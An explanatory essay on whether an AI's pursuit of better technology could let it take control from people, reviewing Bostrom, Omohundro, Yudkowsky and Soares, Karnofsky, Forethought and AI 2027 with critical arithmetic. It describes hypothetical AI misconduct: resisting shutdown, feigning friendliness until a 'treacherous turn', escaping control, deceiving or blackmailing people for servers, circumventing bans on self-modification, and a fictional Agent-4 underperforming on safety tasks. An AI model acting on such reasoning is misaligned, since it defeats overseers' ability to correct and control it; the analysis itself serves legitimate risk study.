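# Technological perfection as an instrumental goal: how an AI might use technical superiority to displace human control

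## What the argument claims

In 2012, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "technological perfection" for the pursuit of better technology, a goal he expected many advanced AI systems to share. Faster computers and cheaper factories, for example, would help both an AI built to cure a disease and one built to make paperclips. This claim is often accompanied by another, that an AI that invented things much faster than people do might acquire tools people could not counter, use them to end human control, and then pursue its goal with nobody able to stop it.

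The first claim is about motive and the second is about means, and either can be true without the other. An AI might have good reason to want better technology but be unable to invent it, or it might invent a great deal and have no reason to use any of it against people. Bostrom's 2012 paper is mostly about motive.

### Final goals and instrumental goals

A final goal is something an agent values for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it pursues because doing so helps to achieve a final goal. The usual illustration is a robot whose only final goal is to fetch coffee. *Terminal Goals and Instrumental Goals*, a page accompanying the recent AI risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains that the robot needs no survival instinct to avoid destruction. It only has to notice that it can't fetch coffee if it is destroyed. An instrumental goal lasts only as long as it is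 useful, so if sacrificing itself were the best way to get the coffee delivered, the robot might do so more readily than a person would.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, defended two theses about such goals. One is the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. By intelligence he meant roughly skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. A superintelligence, an AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in almost every cognitive domain, could therefore care about nothing except counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. He allowed for a few limits, since a very simple mind may lack the memory for complicated motives, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is about what is possible, not how hard it would be to give a superintelligence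 a particular goal, though Bostrom thought simple goals would be easier to build in than human values.

One objection is that the wider case for catastrophe uses the word "intelligence" in two senses. *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?* ("xrisk" is short for existential risk) argues that the claim about a superintelligence escaping human control assumes general intelligence, whereas the orthogonality thesis assumes only instrumental intelligence. If so, the two premises cannot be combined. The objection seems to have limited force against an argument about technology, since inventing machines and outmanoeuvring opponents are both forms of means-ends reasoning. It would be stronger if the breadth of mind needed for those tasks also led an AI to reconsider its final goal. Bostrom replies to that worry only that an agent could have superb instrumental skill and still lack whatever faculty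 is needed to fully grasp moral facts.

Bostrom's second thesis, instrumental convergence, is that agents with many different final goals would pursue some of the same instrumental goals. *Instrumental Convergence*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, compares them to drivers who head for different destinations but almost all stop for fuel. In an essay on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the philosopher John Danaher compared such goals to what Daniel Dennett calls "good tricks" in evolution. Eyesight, for example, helps in so many environments that unrelated lineages have evolved it repeatedly. Danaher noted that Bostrom's idea is broader than Dennett's because it has to hold across many final goals as well as many environments.

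Bostrom discussed five candidate instrumental goals: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, cognitive enhancement, technological perfection and acquiring resources. He expected that even an observer who knew almost nothing about a superintelligence's final goal could use the thesis to predict some of what it would pursue. But he thought its particular actions might well surprise everyone.

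### Omohundro's drives

Bostrom acknowledged an earlier source for the idea, *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. Such systems would model and improve themselves. They would express their goals as a utility function, a numerical measure of how desirable each outcome is, and guard that function against changes. They would also protect themselves from harm, acquire resources and use them efficiently.

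In a March 2008 talk on the paper, later published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro used the example of a chess-playing robot. A better algorithm or a faster way of learning would improve the robot's play in every later game, so changes to its own software and hardware are unusually valuable. A robot that is switched off can't play chess, so it also has reason to resist being switched off. Omohundro doubted that barriers would help much. If self-modification served the robot's goal, he argued, the robot would treat a ban on it as a problem to solve, perhaps by building a second agent to run the forbidden computations.

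Part of Omohundro's case rests on a theorem from economics. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles, using up time and energy without ending up anywhere it likes better. To avoid all such losses, an agent must act as if it were maximising expected utility, which is the value of each possible outcome to the agent, weighted by its probability and summed. He concluded that a self-improving AI would remove its own irrationalities unless doing so took too many resources. Bostrom was less convinced, because an agent that never expects to meet anyone able to exploit its inconsistencies loses little by keeping them and saves the effort of removing them.

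*Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) sorts Omohundro's list of drives into four groups. One of them, "efficiency", is the closest thing in his work to technological perfection. A system uses resources once to discover an efficiency improvement and put it in place, then benefits from it for the rest of the system's life. The sooner the system makes the improvement, the more it gains.

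A little arithmetic shows both the pull of this reasoning and its limit. Suppose that a new algorithm costs 50 units of effort and saves one unit a year for ever, starting now. If an agent counts each year's saving at a fraction d of the year before, the whole stream is worth

1 + d + d² + … = 1 / (1 − d).

With a discount factor d of 0.99, the stream is worth 100 units and the agent should acquire the algorithm, but with d at 0.9 the stream is worth only 10 and the agent should not. The cases differ only in the agent's patience, with the same technology and final goal in both.

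Bostrom kept the underlying idea but dropped the word "drive" because, to him, it suggested a psychological urge of the kind people sometimes resist with willpower. People fill out tax returns to avoid trouble that would interfere with their other aims, but nobody would normally say they have a drive to do it.

### The passage on technological perfection

Bostrom argued that agents will often want better technology as a means to their other goals. In the simplest case, better technology lets an agent get more of what it values from the same inputs. He gave the example of an AI that might want more efficient algorithms so that its mental functions run faster on the hardware it already has. He also noted that better engineering would let an agent build a wider range of structures more quickly and reliably, with less energy and fewer or cheaper materials. Danaher added that an AI is itself a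 piece of technology, and so would probably try to build such improvements into itself.

Bostrom weighed these gains against the time and resources the agent needs to obtain the technology, learn to use it and integrate it with what it already uses. He gave no formula, but the trade-off implies that the agent has reason to adopt a technology when the gain, measured by its own final goal, outweighs the total time and resources required.

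The words "its own" matter here, as the case of the handloom weavers shows. Mechanised looms made textile production more efficient but threatened to make the weavers' skills worthless, so the Luddites among the weavers may have had good instrumental reasons to oppose them. Bostrom argued that people can resist a superior machine for reasons other than ignorance. Whether a technology is better depends on the social setting and on whose final goals one uses to judge it, and he held that "technological perfection" is a widely shared goal only in that special sense.

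This qualification makes the claim easier to defend but less informative. Taken strictly, it comes close to saying that agents have reason to seek whatever technology is worth having given their goals, which hardly anyone would dispute. The thesis gets its content from a further judgement about the world, that for a great many final goals and situations the gains from much better technology would be large and the drawbacks comparatively small. The example of the weavers also suggests a danger, since an AI's improvements could displace people as the power loom displaced the weavers.

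Bostrom's boldest statement concerns a singleton, a term he introduced in *What is a Singleton?* (2005) for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the major features of its domain. A democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine could qualify. In the 2012 paper, he considered only a superintelligence that faces no significant rivals or opposition and can set global policy alone. He wrote that such an agent would have instrumental reason to perfect the technologies that made it better able to shape the world as it preferred. He expected these to include self-replicating spacecraft and a very capable form of manufacturing, possibly at the molecular scale.

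Bostrom listed exceptions even for the singleton, in footnote 16. It might foresee no use for a technology. Development might take more resources than the expected benefit justifies, especially if the singleton discounts the future steeply, as the impatient agent in the arithmetic above does. One of its final goals might forbid certain lines of development. A singleton unsure of its own stability might avoid inventions that would help rebels, or that would do terrible damage if its rule collapsed. It might also have made an irrevocable commitment not to build something. He added that some present-day reasons for developing technology, such as unwanted arms races, would not apply to a singleton.

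That last remark suggests that an AI with rivals could have a motive for invention that a singleton lacks. Bostrom did not develop the point. Elsewhere in the paper, he wrote that strategic considerations complicate the instrumental reasons of a superintelligence that may have powerful rivals, in ways not yet fully understood.

### From better technology to control

Bostrom describes a singleton perfecting its technology when it has no opponents left to displace. He does not explain in that passage how the AI gained control, so an argument that technology would bring an AI to that position has to draw on other material.

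"The Superintelligent Will" contains part of the argument. In its discussion of cognitive enhancement, Bostrom argued that an agent would place a very high instrumental value on improving its own mind if it had fairly unbounded goals and was in a position to become the first superintelligence, and so perhaps to gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. He added in his conclusions that even an AI that cared only about the digits of pi would in many situations have reason to acquire unlimited resources and "if possible, to eliminate potential threats to itself and its goal system". A footnote adds that humans might be threats and are certainly physical resources.

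The link between technology and control is clearest in Bostrom's 2005 note. He wrote that an agency with a decisive lead, won through a breakthrough in AI or molecular nanotechnology, could use its superiority to stop others from catching up. The agency could equally be a state, a group of people or a machine.

Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which contains a scenario of an AI takeover, uses the term "decisive strategic advantage". In *Superintelligence 7* (2014), Katja Grace summarises this as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) defines it more strictly, requiring the leader to have effective countermeasures against every possible move by its opponents. By that standard, an AI with far better weapons than any army would still fall short if its opponents could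 cut the power to its data centres. Grace also pointed out that all the running copies of an AI system might together be more capable than the rest of humanity and still give the system no strategic advantage, because different people might control different copies and use them for different ends.

Put together, the full argument has four steps:

1. The AI has reason to seek better technology, because better technology would serve its final goal.
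2. It can invent that technology, and can do so well ahead of people and of rival systems.
3. Its lead gives it control, so that people can no longer stop it.
4. It uses that control to prevent anyone from interrupting its work.

Bostrom's passage on technological perfection supports the first step, subject to the exceptions he listed. It gives almost no support to the second and third, which depend on how invention works and on how conflicts turn out. The conclusion also gets weaker with each uncertain step. If each of the four steps had a probability of 80 per cent given the ones before it, the probability of all four would be about 41 per cent.

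Danaher's reconstruction of the 2014 book, on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2014), reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. Its three premises are that the first superintelligence could obtain a decisive strategic advantage, that its final goals could be almost anything, and that it would probably seek resources without limit. Since human bodies contain useful matter and people depend on many other resources, such an AI could have both the power and the reason to do things that lead to human extinction. This version takes the AI's ability to gain control as a premise, while the four-step version needs an explanation of how the AI gains it. People are in danger here because the AI seeks resources, rather than because they might interfere with it, as in the last step of the four-step version.

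The fourth step depends heavily on the third. An AI may have reason to avoid interruption from the start, as Omohundro's chess robot does, but acting on that reason is risky until its lead is secure. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argued that an AI which could plausibly but not confidently defeat humanity is less threatening, both because it is less likely to win and because those lower odds give it less motive to fight when it could cooperate. Its choice depends on how the expected utility of cooperation compares with that of an attack that might fail.

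The argument also implies that good behaviour by a weak AI is poor evidence of how a strong one would behave. Bostrom called the danger a "treacherous turn", in which an unfriendly AI that understood its position would act friendly until human opposition no longer mattered. Danaher found the reasoning plausible but thought it had serious consequences, since no amount of testing could then rule the danger out, and an AI that people already use might be hiding its intentions. He suspected that Bostrom would accept a long record of harmless behaviour as grounds for heavily discounting the risk, but could not find that qualification in the chapter.

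## The case that rapid invention would let an AI take control

Bostrom's 2012 paper did not explain how an AI would invent better technology before everyone else, or how those inventions would give it control. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* tries to explain both, as does *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, and Soares is its president. Bostrom's account depends on one AI project getting far ahead of its rivals, while Yudkowsky and Soares rely more on the claim that human minds and technology fall far short of what physics allows.

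### The six superpowers

Bostrom thinks people dominate other animals because of a fairly small addition to the mental abilities that animals already had. An AI might have a very different mix of abilities from a person, so he asks which abilities would matter most for taking control. *Superintelligence 8*, a set of notes from a 2014 online reading group on his book, lists the six he picked, which he called "cognitive superpowers".

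| Superpower | What an AI could use it for |
|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Raising its own intelligence |
| Strategizing | Reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition |
| Social manipulation | Winning support, influencing people's decisions, escaping human control |
| Hacking | Stealing hardware, money and infrastructure, escaping human control |
| Technology research | Creating military force, surveillance or space transport |
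| Economic productivity | Earning money to spend on a takeover |

Technology research can give an AI things that nobody else has, while hacking and social manipulation mostly give it the use of things that people already have. Such research could also make the AI less dependent on human helpers, since an army of machines would not rely on soldiers who might change their minds. The AI need not be good at technology research at the start. In Bostrom's account, an AI that was good only at AI research could use that skill to build the abilities it lacked.

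Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined ability of the rest of global civilisation, so an AI would not qualify merely by out-inventing every individual company. An AI that could out-invent the rest of the world could probably also arm itself better, so the step from technology to control looks short. It is harder to explain how any AI would get so far ahead.

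In his review of Bostrom's book, the computer scientist Ernest Davis doubted that more intelligence reliably brings more power. He pointed out that brains grew much more before humans appeared than in the last step to humans, yet the earlier growth brought no comparable gain in power. Bostrom expected the relation of a supercomputer to a person to be like that of a person to a mouse, but Davis asked, "what if it is like the relation of an elephant to a mouse?" Elephants have far bigger brains than mice but do not rule over them.

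### How one project could pull away

Muehlhauser and Bostrom argued in *Why We Need Friendly AI* (2014) that a "computing overhang" could make the change from human to machine control sudden. An overhang would build up if computers kept getting cheaper while the software for general intelligence proved very hard to write. Once somebody wrote it, there might be enough cheap hardware for AIs to outnumber people quickly, with each copy running thousands or millions of times faster than a human mind.

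The other is recursive self-improvement. An AI as skilled as people at designing AI could improve itself, and the improved version would be better at making the next improvement. Muehlhauser and Bostrom thought that such an AI might soon surpass humanity in fields such as manufacturing, scientific discovery and strategy. People might then be no more able to negotiate with it than chimpanzees are with people.

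Self-improvement doesn't put one AI ahead of the others if its rivals are improving in the same way. The pace of improvement could, though. As Grace explained in her notes on Bostrom's book, if progress is accelerating, a project that starts just behind the leader may still be far inferior when the leader reaches superintelligence. Even steady doubling shows part of the effect. Suppose that a follower is three months behind the leader on exactly the same path:

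- If capability doubles every year, the leader is 2^0.25, or about 1.2, times as capable as the follower.
- If it doubles every month, the leader is 2³, or 8, times as capable.
- If it doubles every week, the leader is 2¹³, or about 8,000, times as capable.

A three-month lag is realistic, since the historical projects Bostrom examined were a few months to a few years ahead of their followers. But the lag can shrink if ideas leak, and a government may regulate the leader or seize its gains.

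Grace's notes include a dissenting section by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. He argued that new technologies usually spread. A small group with a technical advantage still does research more slowly than the rest of the world combined, and it has reason to sell or lease its technology, which is more useful the more widely people deploy it. A team with a billion-dollar budget would need its productivity to jump about 10,000-fold to outcompete everyone else, which Christiano considered conceivable but unlikely. In the example above, only weekly doubling comes close to that jump, and only if productivity rises in proportion to capability. Christiano did accept that very fast changes in capability could bring a decisive strategic advantage, especially if they took most of the world by surprise. He disagrees with Bostrom mainly about how likely such changes are.

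### From secret preparation to open control

Bostrom's takeover scenario has four phases:

1. **Pre-criticality.** Researchers build a "seed AI", which becomes more and more helpful in improving itself.
2. **Recursive self-improvement.** The AI becomes the main force behind its own progress and sets off an intelligence explosion. It may acquire whatever superpowers it didn't already have.
3. **Covert preparation.** It works out a robust long-term plan, pretends to be friendly and, if necessary, escapes from human control.
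4. **Overt implementation.** It carries out the plan openly, perhaps killing people at the outset to remove opposition.

The AI waits because, as Shulman argued, an attack that might fail is worth less to it than one that will almost certainly succeed. Bostrom's "treacherous turn" comes between the third and fourth phases.

New technology would be most useful to the AI in the last phase, but the AI would have to prepare it in the third, while people could still intervene. It can hide an idea for a weapon much more easily than a factory. Unless it can build what it needs quickly or where nobody is watching, the work of gaining a technical lead could warn people of the takeover, and the scenario requires that they not be warned.

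Bostrom thinks that human-level intelligence would be enough for a "wise singleton" to take over much of the reachable universe. Such a singleton faces no opposition, and is patient and careful about risks to its own existence. On this account, an AI needs superhuman inventiveness mainly to defeat its opponents, and could colonise space afterwards with much less.

### Brains far from the limits of physics

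Yudkowsky and Soares argue that human brains are nowhere near the best minds physics permits. In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a page of their book's online supplement, they write that machines could come close to the physical limits wherever brains fall short. They say the laws of physics allow for geniuses that think tens of thousands of times faster than people, never eat or sleep, copy themselves and trade experiences. They add that a strong advantage in just one or two of these respects might be decisive, even without any improvement in the quality of thought.

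Evolution has not come closer to the limits in billions of years because natural selection is slow. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis* explains this mostly for bodies and materials, but the same process produced brains. A mutation that improves reproductive fitness by 3 per cent, which is a lot for a mutation, takes an average of 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000, and has only a 6 per cent chance of spreading at all.

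Selection also has trouble with designs that need several changes at once. If an improvement requires five genes and each is present in a tenth of the population, the chance that one organism has all five is

0.1⁵ = 1 in 100,000.

An advantage that appears so rarely has almost no chance of becoming established. A human engineer, by contrast, can change five parts of a design in an afternoon. On this view, living things show the minimum of what is possible, and a much better designer could go well beyond it. The argument is persuasive about what physics allows, and aeroplanes and steel already illustrate it, but it does not show how long a better designer would take to do so.

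### What thinking 10,000 times faster would buy

The authors' best-known number comes from comparing transistors with neurons. A transistor can switch billions of times a second, whereas even the fastest neurons fire only about a hundred times a second. Yudkowsky and Soares suppose that it takes 1,000 transistor operations, one after another, to do the work of a single neural spike. Taking one billion switches a second gives

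1,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000 ÷ 100 = 10,000.

Their estimate covers only the information that a spike passes on, not everything needed to simulate a whole neuron. It leaves out the computation that decides whether the neuron fires, though they would be surprised if that computation needed a chain of well over a thousand steps. The claim is about how fast human-style thinking could in principle run on hardware that existed in 2025, not about the speed of any actual AI model.

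A mind running 10,000 times faster than a person would do a little over 27 years of thinking in one day. The machine could also copy itself, and it wouldn't need rest. Even a single copy would get through 240,000 hours of thought a day, which would take someone working 220 eight-hour days a year about 136 years.

None of this shortens an experiment. If a cell culture takes a week to grow, it takes a week however fast the experimenter thinks, and the AI has 192 years in which to think about a result it doesn't have yet. For a project in which thinking and experiments have to alternate, the total time is

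T/s + nE,

where T is the time people would spend thinking, s is the AI's speed compared with theirs, n is the number of experiments that must follow one another, and E is the length of each. Suppose that a human team needs 50 weeks of thought and 50 one-week experiments, or 100 weeks in all. With s at 10,000, the thinking shrinks to about 50 minutes, but the experiments still take 50 weeks. The project goes only twice as fast, and raising s to a million would save less than another hour.

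Yudkowsky and Soares accept that an AI would need time for physical tests, but don't expect the delay to hinder a superintelligence much. Jakub Kraus describes their reasons in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025), a review for the legal and policy site Lawfare. They expect a superintelligence to extract more from existing data, run advanced simulations, and design things with enough margin to work despite remaining uncertainties. They also expect it to use its first experiments to build faster laboratories and tools.

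These methods reduce n and E but don't change s. If better reasoning cut the 50 experiments to 5, the project would take five weeks. If faster equipment then cut each experiment to a day, it would take five days, about 140 times faster than the human team. The overall speed-up therefore depends much less on the 10,000-fold figure than on how far good thinking can replace trial and error. Kraus agreed that the methods could bring very large speed-ups, but thought that something like microscopic self-replicating factories might still be hard to invent, especially for an AI that was only moderately superhuman.

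### Predicting defeat without predicting the weapon

An ordinary chess player can't predict the moves of Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, because anyone who could would play as well as Stockfish does. But the player can easily predict that Stockfish will win. In *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, Yudkowsky and Soares use this example to argue that as an AI gets smarter, it becomes harder to foresee exactly what it will do but easier to foresee that it will reach its goal. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) explains that they distinguish "hard calls" about details from "easy calls" about where things are heading. They consider humanity's defeat an easy call, even though predicting which weapon the AI would use is a hard one.

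Their comparison with the Aztecs facing Spanish guns applies this to technology. People who had never seen a gun had little chance of working out in advance how one kills, and their ignorance didn't protect them. They would have been better off judging the danger by signs that the newcomers knew things they didn't. Another comparison in the book is a cavalry regiment from 1825 fighting a modern army.

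A parable from the book, which the blogger Scott Alexander quotes in *Book Review* (2025), makes a similar point about inventions in general. In a game where each god sponsors a kind of living thing, the god of the hominids announces two million years ago that it has nearly won. The others doubt it, because hominids have no claws, armour or poison. The redwood-god objects that nobody can think their way into orbit, since no part of a hominid's metabolism makes rocket fuel. A bacteria-god remarks that brains have not been much of an advantage so far, which is close to Davis's objection. The parable shows that a long record of brains mattering little did not rule out a sudden change, though it doesn't show that another such change is coming.

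Yudkowsky and Soares also use the Spanish conquest as an example of how far a modest advantage can go. They credit relatively small advantages in science, technology and planning, since the conquistadors' brains were not significantly different from those of the people they conquered. But the Spanish did not win through guns alone. According to Kokotajlo (2020), Cortés made his final assault with about 1,000 Spanish troops and 80,000 to 200,000 local allies, after smallpox had swept the country. Because the two sides were equally intelligent, the case bears only on whether better technology brings control, not on whether greater intelligence brings better technology.

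In chess, at least, the prediction is very safe. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* puts the program's Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength, at 3700, against a human record of 2882. The Elo formula gives the stronger player an expected share of the points equal to

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)),

where D is the difference in ratings. With D at 818, Stockfish should take about 99 per cent of the points, even from the best human player ever rated.

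But that confidence comes from a long record of games in which both sides start with the same pieces. Humanity has no such record against a superintelligence, and an AI without its own power stations, factories or soldiers would start far behind. The Stockfish essay does support Yudkowsky and Soares on a different point. It argues that Stockfish beats humans even though it doesn't understand every position better than every human, so an AI might win a fight for control without being better than people at everything.

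### The objection from unspecified technology

An argument that relies on a weapon nobody can name is hard to test, because if a critic shows that one proposed invention wouldn't work, a defender can always reply that a superintelligence would think of another. Yudkowsky and Soares expected complaints of this kind. *Resources for Chapter 6* lists questions that their book answers, including whether they are imagining impossible science-fiction technology and whether a superintelligence would need a long time to develop a decisive advantage.

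Their main reply is that physical limits are easier to predict than particular inventions. In *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, they call the technologies at the end of the book's takeover story speculative, but think it a safer bet that a superintelligence's technology would come close to those limits. That claim rules out some technologies, such as machines that create energy from nothing. They also argue that, although a scientist in 1850 would have struggled to guess most of the next century's inventions, people have sometimes predicted a technology decades or centuries early by working out what physics allowed.

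Their best example is a 1959 lecture by the physicist Richard Feynman. He calculated that the contents of all the world's books, about 10¹⁵ bits, could fit into a cube one two-hundredth of an inch (about 0.13 millimetres) wide if each bit took up 100 atoms. The storage element of a modern two-terabyte memory card measures 0.6 millimetres a side and holds about a fifty-seventh as much. Feynman was right about the direction of progress long before such cards existed.

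This kind of forecast can show what is physically possible, but not when it will be achieved. The card's storage element has roughly 100 times the volume of Feynman's cube and holds a fifty-seventh as much, so more than 60 years later it still stores data about 6,000 times less densely than he calculated was possible. The case for an AI takeover needs a date, or at least an order of events, because the AI has to reach its decisive technology before people or rival AIs can respond. People can test parts of that claim without knowing what the weapon would be, for example by measuring how many experiments AI systems need to invent something or how quickly competitors copy the result.

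The book gives one detailed scenario, about an AI called Sable, but only as an example. Alexander complained that the scenario depends on an invented technique that makes Sable much smarter when it runs on more chips. He considered this assumption unjustified because it replaced a world of many AIs improving over years with one in which a single AI suddenly becomes dangerous. He argued that if the authors think such a jump is likely, it is the real point of disagreement and they should have spent more time defending it.

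Revolutionary inventions also come late in Sable's rise. It escapes its developer's control and gathers money, computing power and human helpers. It still needs people to keep the data centres running, so it does not try to kill everyone yet. It causes a crisis that leads people to give it far more computing power and to use AI throughout the economy with little supervision. It becomes a full superintelligence only after this. According to Alexander, it stops needing people when it has enough robots and automated factories or invents nanotechnology, whichever happens first.

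## The case that numbers, robots and industry would be enough

Robots and automated factories are the less exotic of the two ways Sable could stop needing people. Factories already build machines, and building more of them requires no new physics. Several writers argue that AIs could outgrow human power mainly by doing familiar things on a much larger scale, with technology that improves gradually. If they are right, people would order most of the machinery themselves and would see it arrive.

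### A population of copies

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made an early version of the argument in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes. He thought an AI with Bostrom's superpowers could defeat humanity, but that AIs no more capable than people would also be dangerous, because there could be so many of them. Training an AI model, the process that creates it, takes far more computation than running it. Whoever trained the first AI able to do any job a person can do remotely could therefore use the same computers to run a vast number of copies.

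Adapting figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, Karnofsky assumed that training would take 10³⁰ operations and that each copy would need 10¹⁴ operations a second. That gives

10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds,

or a little over 300 million years of work. The developer could run about 300 million copies for a year, equal to about 6 per cent of the world's working-age population and over 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces. The result depends on the ratio of two very uncertain numbers. If training took 10²⁸ operations and running costs stayed the same, there would be only 3 million copies. But Karnofsky meant his figure as a starting point, since the copies could earn money to rent more computers and do research on running more copies on each one.

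Karnofsky argues that AIs would try to keep people from switching off their computers by finding a "headquarters", property where they could safely run servers and build equipment. They might pay, deceive or blackmail people into renting it for them, so that on paper it belonged to a human. They might also stay on their developer's servers and pretend to do ordinary work. From there they could make weapons, or break into enough computers to disable everybody else's. He also does not think that keeping the number of AIs small would remove the danger, because an escaped AI could fill the unused computers with copies of itself.

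Karnofsky assumes that the AIs want to overthrow humanity and coordinate with one another to do it, and argues only that they would have the means. His argument depends heavily on the coordination, because he dismisses the idea that rival companies' AIs would balance each other by comparing the total strength of AIs with the total strength of people. That comparison holds only if the AIs are on the same side. If copies working for different owners reported each other's plots, 300 million of them would no more act as a single force than 300 million people do.

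### Factories that build factories

Even a large population of AIs working remotely could not do physical work themselves. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes how they could gain that ability. An industrial explosion is rapid growth in which AI-directed robots and factories build more robots and factories. Forethought expects it to begin after AI has automated most mental work and to go more slowly at first. A developer can start a million copies of a program as soon as it exists, but making the first million copies of a good robot would take years.

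Forethought divides the process into three stages. In the first, human workers would wear cameras and microphones so that an AI could watch them and tell them how to work better. Forethought multiplies three rough factors: about 2 from better individual work, 3 from running every firm as well as the best firms, and 2 from office workers moving into manual jobs once AI has taken theirs. The product is 12, which it rounds to a tenfold rise in physical output. This may be generous, since some of the best firms' advantage comes from better equipment, which advice alone can't provide.

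In the second stage, robots replace the manual workers. A network of factories can grow without human labour if the factories can together make every machine in the network, even if no single robot can copy itself. The third stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines might double in number within days or weeks.

The estimate of one doubling a year is for the second stage, and Forethought reaches it in two ways. One starts from US manufacturing, which in 2022 produced value equal to a little under half of its physical capital. If all that value had gone into new factories and machines, the stock would have doubled in about two years. Forethought thinks that superhuman management might shorten this by a factor of two to four, and that running factories day and night would more than make up for the labour costs left out of the calculation. It therefore estimates a doubling time of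 about a year or less.

The other estimate is based on how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked round the clock and was twice as productive per hour would do $240,000 worth of work a year, so at a price of $100,000 it would pay for itself in five months. But factories must also be built, and building them in weeks would be extremely expensive. Forethought therefore lengthens the estimate to between one and two years, then shortens it to about a year because AI would do the design and management very cheaply.

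Both routes assume that AI can control a robot as well as people control their own bodies, and that the robot economy puts all of its output into further growth. Economies today reinvest about a fifth of their output, and at that rate a one-year doubling time would become five years. Production of solar panels, smartphones and electric cars has doubled about every two years when demand was high, but the world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double. Forethought gives a looser figure elsewhere in the same piece, "on the order of a few years", which suggests that one year is the fast end of its range.

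### From 1 per cent to parity

Suppose that robot-run industry starts at 1 per cent of the size of human industry. To match it, the robots' share has to grow 100-fold, which takes

log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 doublings.

The robots would catch up with human industry in 6.6 years if they doubled every year, or in about 13 if they doubled every two years. Human industry would probably grow in the meantime. If it doubled every 20 years, roughly the pace of the modern world economy, the robots would need a little longer.

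| Doubling time of robot industry | Years to parity if human industry stays the same size | Years to parity if human industry doubles every 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 6.6 | 7.0 |
| 2 years | 13.3 | 14.8 |
| 5 years | 33.2 | 44.3 |

The five-year row shows how much the time to parity depends on reinvestment. An owner who spent most of the output on consumer goods, as people do now, would delay parity by decades.

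Growth could also speed up. Forethought expects robots to get cheaper with production experience, so that their growth rate doubles after every one to five doublings in their number. If it doubles after every three, the first three doublings would last a year each and the next three half a year each, and the robots would reach parity after about 4.7 years instead of 6.6.

Even in the steady one-year case, robot industry would be only 16 per cent as large as human industry after four years, and would overtake it less than three years later. Anyone judging the danger by the robots' current share would be reassured for most of that time. Industrial parity wouldn't by itself bring military parity, since a factory may make solar panels rather than weapons. But whoever controlled the robots' factories could convert them to make weapons, much as governments converted car factories to make tanks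 and aircraft during the Second World War.

### Energy and materials

Robots would make labour cheap, but a rush to build more of them would push up the price of copper, land and electricity. Developers commonly need over a decade to explore a deposit and establish that a mine is worthwhile, then several more years to build it. Forethought's two-year starting figure is based on manufacturing alone, so it leaves out the capital in the mines and power stations that manufacturers depend on.

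Energy sets a limit that is easier to calculate. A solar panel takes between one and four years to generate as much energy as went into making it. If P is that payback time and all the energy goes into making more panels, the stock grows at a rate of 1/P and doubles in

P × ln 2 ≈ 0.7P.

The fastest possible doubling time is therefore between 0.7 and 2.8 years, even if no energy goes to the factories. An industry running on today's solar panels could hardly double every year.

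Forethought replies that shortages of particular materials have never stopped economic growth, because people found substitutes, used less or learned to mine poorer deposits. Slow construction doesn't necessarily limit the growth rate either. If mines take three years to build and industry doubles every year, the robots have to start building now for the eightfold mining capacity they will need in three years. Wind turbines can generate the energy used to make them in about half a year, and solar panels made with less glass could do so sooner than today's panels. The limit on total growth is also very high. Forethought calculates that 5 per cent of the sunlight reaching the Earth could power 10¹⁴ robots that each used as much energy as a human body, whereas manufacturers have so far built fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots.

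These replies are stronger on how large robot industry could become than on how fast it could grow. If the robots used energy and materials about as efficiently as human industry does, they would have to add mining and power capacity equal to half of humanity's current total in the last year before parity, and a quarter of that total the year before. With present-day technology, the slower rows of the table look more realistic than the first.

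### How people hand over control in "AI 2027"

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) tells a detailed story in which robot industry doubles about once a year. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI models, Agent-1 to Agent-5, take over more and more of its work. Scott Alexander, a co-author who later criticised the Sable story, explains in *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that sceptics expect two bottlenecks. A shortage of computing power would slow progress in AI, while regulation and the time needed to build factories would slow its effect on the economy. Together, they think, these would spread the change over decades. *AI 2027* disputes the first bottleneck on the grounds that better researchers get more out of the same computers, and in the story governments loosen the second themselves.

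Research is the first thing people hand over. In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of Agent-4 at about 50 times human speed by September 2027. Together they can do as much thinking as 15 million people, but algorithms improve only about 50 times faster because the copies have to wait for computing power to run their experiments. Karnofsky's 300 million copies would face a similar wait.

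Agent-4 doesn't share its developers' aims, and the developers find signs of this. It does better on some safety tasks when researchers add random noise to the model, as if it had been using part of its ability to do those tasks badly. A memo leaks to the press. But a Chinese project is only two months behind, and an oversight committee votes 6–4 to keep using the model. In the scenario's other ending, the committee makes the opposite decision and people stay in charge.

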